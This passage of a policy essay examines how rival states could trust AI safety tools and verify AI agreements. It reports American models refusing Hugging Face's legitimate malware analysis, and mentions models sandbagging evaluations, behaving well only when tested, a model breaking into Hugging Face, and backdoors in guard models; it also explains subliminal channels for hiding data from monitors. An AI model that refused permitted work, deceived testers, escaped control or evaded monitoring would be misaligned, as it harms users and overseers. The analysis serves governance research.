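A government that has a guard model's weights can run the model on its own computers and keep those computers off the internet. The tax office's messages would then stay in the building, and the monitor's alerts would go to the office's own staff. Neither the supplier nor an order like the American one of June 2026 could shut the monitor off.

To have this independence, the office must take on the supplier's work. It needs suitable chips and people who can maintain the system. It also has to test each new version and then decide when to install it. If it waits too long, the monitor will miss newer kinds of misuse.

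Self-hosting limits the damage that hidden behaviour in a model's weights can do, but it does not remove that behaviour, and no known method is sure to find it. A guard model that only returns a verdict, on a machine with no outside connection, cannot send files to its maker. It could still approve a message it should have blocked, but somebody would first have to get that message into the system. A foreign guard model on an isolated machine therefore poses much less risk of spying than one hosted by its maker, but some risk of sabotage remains.

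A cautious government could reduce that risk by running both an American and a Chinese guard model and blocking whatever either one flags. If each missed 10% of dangerous messages independently, both would miss only 1%. In practice they would probably share some weaknesses, because developers train on similar public text. The office would also get more false alarms. If each model wrongly flagged 2% of harmless messages, the pair would flag between 2% and 4%. But neither supplier could get a message through by controlling only its own model, so a government that trusts neither country would gain this protection for little extra trouble.

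### A classifier built with the US nuclear agency

Foreign governments cannot run or inspect every monitor in this way. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads, had built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The NNSA supplied a list of indicators for separating worrying questions from ordinary ones about subjects such as power stations and nuclear medicine. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, which was about 96% accurate in early tests on artificial conversations, and began monitoring some of Claude's traffic with it.

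The indicators are not public, for a good reason. A full explanation of why one question is more worrying than another could tell a would-be bomb maker which details matter. Publishing how the design was chosen, as cryptographers do, could therefore defeat the classifier's purpose. Foreign experts also cannot rule out hidden behaviour by sending test questions, because Anthropic hosts the classifier.

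Other governments have less at stake than they did with Kaspersky, because they do not have to install the classifier on their own machines. But it can affect their citizens who use Claude. If it flagged a French reactor engineer's question, the engineer could not find out which indicator was responsible or whether the NNSA's criteria were sensible.

France, Britain, Russia and China could at least ask their own weapons scientists to write a list. Most countries have no such scientists, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers from helping them build weapons, which makes it hard to share a full explanation with them. These countries would have to accept a classifier based on a nuclear power's secret judgment or go without one.

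## Alignment methods and the values they are aimed at

Foreigners cannot separate the nuclear classifier from the American judgments built into it. An alignment method is easier to separate from the values it is aimed at, because a developer can take a training method published abroad and use it to instill different values. The evidence suggests that the methods companies publish do spread between countries. The values also spread, inside the models that people download, although people often assume that they stay in their home country.

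### How GRPO works

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in February 2024. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* as a cheaper version of PPO, which OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. In both methods a model produces answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. PPO needs a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and the program compares each answer with the rest of the group:

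advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model replies to "Tell me about Taiwan" in four ways:

1. It describes a self-governing democracy and explains the dispute over its status.
2. It calls Taiwan an inalienable part of China.
3. It says that Taiwan has 200 million people. (The true figure is about 23 million.)
4. It describes the mountains and the climate, accurately, and leaves out politics.

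A grader designed to favor accuracy, and neutrality on disputed questions, might give four answers rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages (each reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation) are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the first and fourth answers more likely and the other two less likely.

Another country's grader might follow a law against separatism and give 0, 1, 0 and 1. The same formula then gives −1, +1, −1 and +1, so the model learns to call Taiwan part of China. The two graders still agree about the wrong population figure and the mountains.

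If all four answers get the same reward, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that question. If a model never gives an acceptable answer, its developer has to train it on some examples first. So a country that borrows the formula still needs its own grader, and probably its own example answers.

DeepSeek first used GRPO for mathematics, sampling 64 answers to each question, and raised a small model's score on competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. Guo, Yang and colleagues, in the *Nature* paper on DeepSeek-R1 (2025), describe using it for safety as well. They trained a safety grader on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. If each answer took a minute to label and another to check, the labelling would take about 3,500 hours, or two years' work for one person. Even a small country could afford this, though not the cost of training a leading model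 from scratch.

Distrust of DeepSeek is a poor reason to avoid GRPO. GRPO's formula has no unexplained constant like the Q in Dual_EC_DRBG, developers choose their own settings, and a competent team can write its own implementation.

### Methods that crossed borders

Western developers adopted GRPO quickly. In 2025, the American chipmaker Nvidia used it to train its largest Llama-Nemotron model, and in June of that year the French company Mistral used a modified version for Magistral, its first reasoning model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, also started from GRPO for Olmo 3, but left out the step that divides by the standard deviation. Researchers in Singapore had found that this step gives too much weight to questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Without it, the advantages in the Taiwan example would be 0.5 and −0.5, and training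 would still push the model in the same directions. Olmo 3's training also used changes from DAPO, a version of GRPO developed by the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University.

Methods have gone the other way too. The February 2025 edition of DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model credits Anthropic's "constitutional AI", in which a model judges answers against written principles. Anyone who uses that method can write new principles. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5-VL, from the same month, describes training with direct preference optimisation, a method from Stanford University in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate grader.

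Western researchers also study safety on Chinese open-weight models. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and checked how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The first paper on emergent misalignment, by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), showed the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues then reproduced it in several model families, including a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop.

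Chinese developers have continued to publish material. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot's releases alongside the model included a technical report and tools for running AI agents at scale.

### Four alignment targets

| Text | Models covered | Main demand | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | General-access Claude models | Do not undermine human oversight; then act ethically | Anthropic |
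| Microsoft's draft code (September 2026) | Microsoft's own MAI models, from 2027 | Stay under human control, even if a task fails | Microsoft |
| Chinese content rules (2023 and 2025) | Services offered to the public in China | Avoid forbidden content, including content against "core socialist values" | The company, then the regulator |
| US order on neutrality (July 2025) | Language models bought by federal agencies | Be truthful and ideologically neutral | The agency that buys the model |

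The two company texts set out how a model should behave in general. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is written mainly for Claude to read, and the company wants all its other guidance and training to be consistent with it. Anthropic admits that Claude may not always follow the text and promises to report where Claude falls short. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described his company's draft as a constitution of sorts. Microsoft does not yet train its models on the draft.

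The texts differ most on political content. Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and not to help anyone persecute dissidents or journalists. Chinese rules forbid models from inciting subversion or separatism, and Chinese courts have convicted dissidents of both.

President Trump's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Its chief example of a dogma to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the American left supports and Trump's party opposes, so critics can fairly object that the order's idea of neutrality is partisan. But the order's reach is narrow, because a company can sell a different model to everyone else. The order also sets no pass mark, and vendors can show that they comply by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions and evaluation results.

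China's rules go further and also cover the training data. Under GB/T 45654 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, 2025), a developer must reject a data source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy", and a second person must approve every label used for safety training. The standard is much less specific about the training method. It suggests fine-tuning the model on the labelled data, as a developer in California would probably also do.

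### Agreement on human control

The two companies and the Chinese standards committee, TC260, agree most closely on human control. Under Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) lists further rules. A model working alone needs an agreed stopping point and new permission to continue past it. It may not hide its actions from human auditors, and it must fail at a task if success would seriously violate the code. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) also lists a ban on models hiding their reasoning.

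Anthropic's constitution likewise asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may refuse to do something it considers wrong, but it should not lie or sabotage work to get its way. TC260's Framework 3.0 warns about models that disable shutdown programs, and its proposed standard for AI agents would require an emergency stop. A model that disabled its own shutdown mechanism would be unacceptable under all three. China's content rules and the American order deal with other matters, so no government had yet required developers to train models toward this shared aim.

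The texts agree less about which humans should be in control. Anthropic's constitution gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say when people responsible for Claude disagree about safety. It bases this on current law and custom, which make Anthropic responsible for Claude, rather than on any special wisdom of the company. Microsoft ranks its own code first, then the policies of the organisation that deploys the model, then the user's preferences. An Indonesian ministry could agree that humans should control AI and still object that the people with final authority work for an American company.

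*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) found that countries similarly share words such as "privacy" and "security" but interpret them differently. The United Nations University report, funded by the Chinese AI company SenseTime, suggests that developers disclose how a system was designed and how it works, so that each institution can compare it with its own principles. This seems more realistic than negotiating one text for everyone. Disclosure would not give the ministry control of a model that runs on Anthropic's computers, though the ministry could turn off an open-weight model that it ran itself.

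### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has also made a safety choice that no Chinese content rule required. When UK AISI and CAISI tested its Kimi K3 model, the safeguards did not block offensive hacking, and the model helped without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October 2026, Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with reduced hacking ability. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) links the decision to growing fears of AI-powered attacks.

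Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
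| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many as Kimi K3. The new training raised the success rate by about 48 percentage points. Without the cuts it would have added about 57, so Moonshot gave up roughly a sixth of the improvement. An attacker who wants a stronger free model can download DeepSeek's, and anyone with Kimi's weights can try to train the missing skills back in.

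The cuts made Kimi worse at hacking but did not teach it to refuse anything, so they are an alignment technique only in a loose sense. They are still good evidence of a shared concern, because Moonshot made its own product worse at something customers might pay for. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the announcement unusually frank but points out that nobody outside the company could check the figures before the weights came out on 4 November (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Outsiders can now measure how well the released model hacks, but to measure the effect of the cuts they would also need the version that Moonshot kept.

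### Targets that travel with a model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also gets the values its developer trained into it. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla report which found that seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many companies' models, were Chinese with open weights. Many users of these models are outside China and never chose a Chinese alignment target, and may have wanted only a cheap model that writes good code.

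People sometimes choose a model because of the values it was aligned to. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the platform's staff tried to analyse the malicious code with commercial American models. Hall reports that these models refused some of the work because of their safety restrictions, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model. The American developers had intended the restrictions to stop attackers.

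A model's new owner can also change the values it is trained toward. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on some 40,000 prompts. This took far less work than training R1 itself, and the company did not need DeepSeek's help or permission.

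The replacement was not quite complete. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller model from the same series. The model answered freely in its normal form, but some refusals that matched the Chinese government's line came back when the researchers stored its weights less precisely, a common way to save memory. A government that retrains a foreign model therefore has to test the exact version it will use.

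### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government and a company in the same country can also disagree about what a model should refuse. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" instead.

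Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with data about ordinary people. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use and that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. Both positions were reasonable, since elected governments normally set the rules for their armies and suppliers can normally decline to sell something they think unsafe.

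On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

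The dispute was formally about a contract, but it extended to the values Claude is trained to follow. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in March that the policy preferences in Claude's constitution could "pollute" the military supply chain. American officials talk about Chinese models in much the same way, though Michael was objecting to values Anthropic had published, not to a suspected backdoor.

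A company can ease such conflicts by training different models for different customers. Anthropic did this in June 2025 with Claude Gov, which refuses less often when officials work with classified material. Two agencies in Washington could therefore use models with different targets while banks in Frankfurt and Chicago use the same model.

### Methods that companies keep to themselves

GRPO spread because DeepSeek published it. Hall notes that OpenAI and Anthropic keep the details of their most powerful models secret. Those details probably include some of their best alignment methods. A government could read a company's published principles and still not know how to train a model that follows them as well as the company's does.

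Secrecy may only delay the spread of a method. OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how the model was trained. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published its method. But that method improved reasoning, so a rival could tell from benchmark scores whether its own version worked. Alignment is harder to copy this way, because a model may behave well in tests only because it recognises that it is being tested. Distillation trains one model on another's answers, but nobody has shown that it reliably copies the original model's behaviour in situations those answers did not cover.

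Anthropic has shared the values it wants Claude to have more freely than the methods it uses to instill them, which is the reverse of the usual expectation. It has put Claude's constitution in the public domain, so a laboratory in Beijing may train a model on it. It has not published the full set of training data and graders that it uses to make Claude follow the text.

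## Checking an agreement between states that distrust each other's instruments

Two rival governments could agree to limit AI without sharing values or training methods, but each would want evidence that the other was complying. If the United States and China promised not to release any model that scores above 30% on a certain hacking test, China would need the true scores of closed American models, but no American company would give Chinese inspectors the weights.

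The evidence would have to come from an instrument inside the inspected country, such as a sensor, a chip or a test program. The inspecting state must know that the instrument's reports are true, and the inspected state must know that they contain only what both sides agreed to share. A state that builds the instrument itself can settle its own concern but not the other state's. American officials would suspect that a Chinese-built instrument was being used to spy, and Chinese officials would suspect that the results from an American-built one were rigged.

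### A second message inside a signature

American engineers faced this problem in 1978, when the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles. The missiles would be spread among 1,000 silos, some of them empty. The Soviets were supposed to learn how many silos were full but not which ones, because knowing which ones would let them target only the full silos.

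Each report from the silos would carry a digital signature so that the Americans could not forge it. The Americans wanted to read every report before it left. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering work on US nuclear weapons, realised that reading the reports was not enough, because the signature could carry a second message that only its intended recipient would notice. He called this a subliminal channel.

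An instrument can hide data in its signatures because many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, which gives the same report a vast number of valid signatures. Suppose the instrument's maker wants to smuggle out the ten bits 0110100101. The instrument tries random numbers until it gets a signature that ends in those bits. This takes about 1,024 tries on average, which a modern chip can do in a moment. The signature is still valid, and if the maker scrambles the ten bits with a secret key beforehand, they look random to everyone else.

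The channel Simmons first found could hide only a couple of bits per signature, but later versions hid a couple of hundred. Ten bits would be enough to identify any one of 1,000 silos, because they have 1,024 possible values.

An instrument in an AI data centre might report once a minute, with ten bits in each report that nobody can explain. At 14,400 bits a day, leaking a model with a trillion eight-bit parameters would take about 1.5 million years. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in 26 minutes, and a spy who had already stolen an encrypted copy of the model could then read it. The inspected state therefore has to worry most about short secrets, and should keep them where the instrument cannot reach them.

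It can also insist on a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each report. The two sides would also have to fix the length and timing of reports, because sending one slightly early or late can encode a bit of information.

### Information barriers for warheads

Inspectors can measure a sealed container's radiation to check whether it holds a nuclear warhead, but the full measurement would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began working together on this problem. Their solution was an information barrier, a closed box in which a detector takes the full measurement and a simple computer compares it with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The box then lights a green or red lamp, so the inspector learns only whether the object passed.

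The inspector still has to trust the information barrier, and one remedy is to design it jointly. Britain later developed one with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, so that engineers from both countries understood every part of it.

Random selection guards against a rigged copy of a sound design. The host supplies ten identical boxes, and the inspectors choose which to use and which to take home and dismantle. They cannot take home a box that has measured a warhead, because it might have stored secrets. If the host had rigged five of the ten and the inspectors dismantled five at random, the chance that they would find no rigged boxes is 1 in 252. If the host had rigged only one, the chance that the inspectors would use it for a given measurement is 1 in 10.

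Random selection fails if inspectors can take a rigged box apart without noticing anything wrong, so designers prefer very simple parts. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, then both at Princeton University, described a prototype built around the 6502, a 1975 processor also used in the Apple II computer. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, few enough to examine under a microscope. Factories made the surviving chips decades ago, when nobody could have known they would be used in arms inspections.

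No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to count warheads. The project with Russia ended in 2002 without being put into use.

### Proving which model took the test

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) looks at how one state could check another's model evaluations. The states would have to make sure that they were testing the right model, that the test exposed neither side's secrets, and that it measured what they cared about.

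To prove which model it is testing, the developer can first give the inspectors a hash of the weights, which commits it to one exact file without revealing the contents. The developer then loads the weights into a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip computes the hash again, and the inspectors check that it matches the first.

The sealed area also helps prove that the test ran as stated. Both governments approve the test program in advance, and the chip runs only that program. The developer never sees the secret test questions, and the testers never see the weights. At the end, the chip signs a short certificate containing the result and hashes of the weights and the program. For the imaginary treaty on hacking, the result could be a single bit that shows whether the model scored above 30%, like the lamp on a warhead inspector's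 box. The chip could sign the certificate twice, with an American algorithm and with China's SM2, because algorithm agility works for signatures.

All this depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. A state that extracted the key could sign certificates for tests that never happened. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this technology soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined and well-funded state. In 2025, Nvidia's version also did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, which the largest models require.

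The developer could still pass the test with one model and then offer the public another. To prevent this, every chip that serves the model could sign the same hash. Inspectors could also pick some of the public model's past answers at random and regenerate them from the tested weights, on computers that both sides trust. If 1% of the answers had come from a different model, a sample of 300 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. However, the same model can give slightly different answers on different chips because they round numbers differently. Inspectors would need to control those differences or agree on how large a difference to allow.

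A state might also train a second model in secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore treat undeclared computing as half the problem. Inspectors would have to account for all the work that known data centres do and make sure there are no hidden ones. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours each day. If its declared and checked jobs add up to 235,000, only 5,000 remain, which leaves little room to train a large undeclared model. This method, called compute accounting, cannot rule out violations that need little computing.

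None of these mechanisms ensures that the test itself is any good. A developer could train its model to do badly on purpose when tested for hacking ability, and the certificate would then accurately record a misleading score. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could do the testing and reveal only its conclusions. But both sides would first have to rule out a backdoor in that system, and no known method is sure to find one.

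### Chips with built-in guarantees

The most ambitious proposal would pair every advanced AI chip with an inspector's instrument in a sealed enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes this instrument, a "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and everything outside it. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside.

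The guarantee processor could monitor what goes in and out of the AI chip and sign statements about it. Processors on thousands of chips could combine their records into one statement, for example that a model's training stayed below an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. The processors could also enforce rules by stopping a training run that broke them.

The design would be public so that every government could study it. But a government also needs to know that the factory built what the design shows. Petrie and colleagues accept that all parties would have to be satisfied that the supply chain is secure. They are confident that some version is feasible, though early versions might be less secure and support only simple rules. Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could probably go from design to testing in under two years and then be fitted to existing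 chips.

The enforcement features would make states fear being cut off. Under one option, each guarantee processor would disable its AI chip unless it installed an update every three months or so. Whoever issued the updates could then switch off another country's AI. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could share control over the rules. If five states had votes and four had to approve each update, no single state could impose a rule on the others, but any two could block an update. If the deadline still applied, blocking an update would stop everyone's chips. States that only wanted to verify each other's claims could leave enforcement out, and would probably find the rest easier to accept.

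The table compares this proposal with the alternatives that Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart describe.

| Mechanism | What it assumes | What is ready | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | The chip's maker is honest and nobody can extract its keys | Simple versions are already common | Protection against a well-funded state, and a way to check that a finished chip matches its design |
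| Guarantee processors | Every party trusts the supply chain | A published concept | A working, tamper-proof product |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Both sides have vetted the taps | Some designs could fit existing chips | Suitable taps, and a way to tell from the traffic that the chips did only the declared work |
| Power meters and repeated sample jobs | Computing work has a predictable power use | Some designs could fit existing chips | Computers that both sides trust, and a defence against jobs designed to fool the check |
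| Inspectors who count chips | The host lets them into its data centres | Could start at once | Evidence of what the chips compute |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Some of the people involved will talk, or lie badly | Needs little new technology | Evidence that it would catch a loyal, well-chosen team |
| Spying | Agencies can find the violation | Already happens | Proof that a state can show to others |

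Baker and colleagues propose combining several of these checks, so that a cheating state would have to defeat them all. As with a pair of guard models, the weaknesses would partly overlap, because a state that can hide a data centre from satellites has probably also chosen its staff carefully. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in such checks, but that until much more research is done, a determined state could probably get round the technical ones.

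### The H20 chip and American plans to track exports

A dispute over an ordinary commercial chip showed how China might react to American verification hardware. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts as saying Nvidia already had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely.

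Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and argued that such features would help hackers. The Chinese regulator published no evidence of either. It may also have had a commercial motive, since China wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But the Chip Security Act, which US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of servers to catch smugglers.

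A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signal quickly. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signal goes from a server in Singapore to the chip and back within five milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot speed it up. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could leave a cheap device in Singapore to answer for it. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem.

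In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. A year later, American officials still relied heavily on licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was the best Nvidia chip China could buy, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That month the Commerce Department also tightened the rules on chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers can rent. These restrictions on sales and access do not require a tracker in the chip.

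Hardware is harder to trust than the safety tools that run on it. A government that distrusts a foreign test program can have its own programmers write another, but few countries can make an advanced AI chip. Chips are also far harder to inspect. Those in the H20's family have about 80 billion transistors, more than 20 million times as many as the 6502. Taking one chip apart destroys it and gives inspectors little information about the next one. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its published design as an unsolved problem.

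A chip that can report its location or refuse an unlicensed job is useful to an inspector, but it also closely resembles what the Chinese regulator accused Nvidia of selling. Petrie and colleagues hoped that US export controls would help create demand for their guarantee processors. If the technology were first introduced to enforce American controls, China would have good reason not to accept it later as a neutral instrument. A separate device outside the AI chip, made of simple parts and built jointly by both countries, would have a better chance of being accepted.

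### What rivals could safely study together

Governments will trust such devices more if their own experts helped develop them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) considers which kinds of research rivals could do together at low risk. The risks it considers are that joint work could advance dangerous abilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let a partner do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

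They found that research on verification mechanisms and on shared protocols, such as agreed procedures for handling an incident, was the most suitable for cooperation. Engineers can design a tamper-proof box without seeing anyone's model. Joint evaluations carry more risk. A good test of whether a model can help make a virus contains knowledge about making viruses, and a team has to know how a model works to get the best performance out of it.

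Sceptics object that safety research is hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Training from human preferences began partly as safety research and made chatbots far more useful, so a partner could use such research to improve its systems' abilities and ignore safety. Both sides also learn how to cheat from work on verification, since engineers test a tamper-proof box by trying to break into it. Sceptics also worry that scientists who meet to discuss seals and sensors can recruit one another as spies.

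These objections are stronger against sharing models, data or unpublished attacks than against open research on seals and signatures, which cryptographers in both countries already publish. Taking part in such research also lets a state look for hidden flaws in a design before others adopt it, as delegates did at ISO.

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) similarly argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

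### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

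Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. At talks with Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the alert system as one for incidents that threaten national security.

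Xi visited the White House later that week, and the two governments announced a dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the American text uses "SI" and the Chinese one "AI". The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither text mentions inspections or shared tests.

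Bessent went a little further in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

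The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) covers both men's remarks. The day after the meeting, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

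That pledge would be very hard to check. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work. An inspector would need access to military command systems, which are among the last things either country would open to the other. Even a perfect record of an officer pressing a button would not show whether the officer had time to think.

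### What a channel can do without trusted instruments

An incident channel is useful even if neither side trusts the other's instruments, because the recipient can check some warnings independently. Suppose the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese cloud company instead. Beijing might have taken the break-in for an attack by the US government. An American official could have sent the internet addresses the model was using through the channel. Chinese engineers could then have blocked those addresses and seen for themselves whether the break-in stopped.

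They could not have checked a claim that an attack was an accident. A government could attack on purpose and then apologise for a runaway model. The excuse would become less believable each time, so the channel might still discourage governments from using that excuse repeatedly.

Nuclear rivals have checked each other's warnings against their own observations for decades. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the launch and impact areas. The notice prevented misunderstanding, and each side could check its accuracy with its own satellites and radar. No satellite can detect that an AI model has escaped from a laboratory's test environment, so silence on an AI warning channel would not mean that nothing had gone wrong. A government might also keep quiet because a warning would reveal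 how its models fail.

A channel is also useless if nobody answers. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The missing details about staffing are therefore important.

### Whether separate national tools rule out verification

Separate evaluations would make verification harder but not impossible. If the United States and China each insisted on their own hacking test, a developer could run both on the same model inside the same sealed environment. The agreement could then treat a model as too dangerous if it failed either test, so that neither country could let its own models through by writing an easy test. Running both tests would take more work and, as with two guard models, produce more false alarms. Mutual recognition would take less work, but it requires more trust than these two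 states have.

Duplicating some instruments can also help. An American tap and a Chinese tap on the same cable should produce the same record, and a difference would show that one was faulty or rigged, though not which one. The host would still have to stop the foreign tap from leaking secrets, so each extra instrument needs its own precautions.

Chips are different because a certificate from the chip that ran a model is only as trustworthy as the chip itself. If American data centres used only American chips and Chinese ones only Chinese chips, each government would have to trust chips made by the other country's companies. To avoid this, the two states would need at least one device, however small, that both had helped to design and could check. No such device was ready when the 2024 and 2025 proposals appeared.

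Until rival states have an instrument they both trust, they could agree on things they can verify by other means. The American–Soviet arms agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers rather than warheads, largely because satellites could count silos but not see inside a missile. Each side used its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. An early AI agreement might likewise limit the number of chips in large data centres, which visiting inspectors could count, and leave the behaviour of the models for later.

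## Keeping test results comparable across borders

Two honest testers may get different results when they measure how dangerous a model is, whereas two inspectors counting the chips in a data centre should get the same number. To have common safety rules for models, countries need to agree on what counts as an incident, how dangerous a model is allowed to be, and whose test results they will act on. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) calls the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods a major gap.

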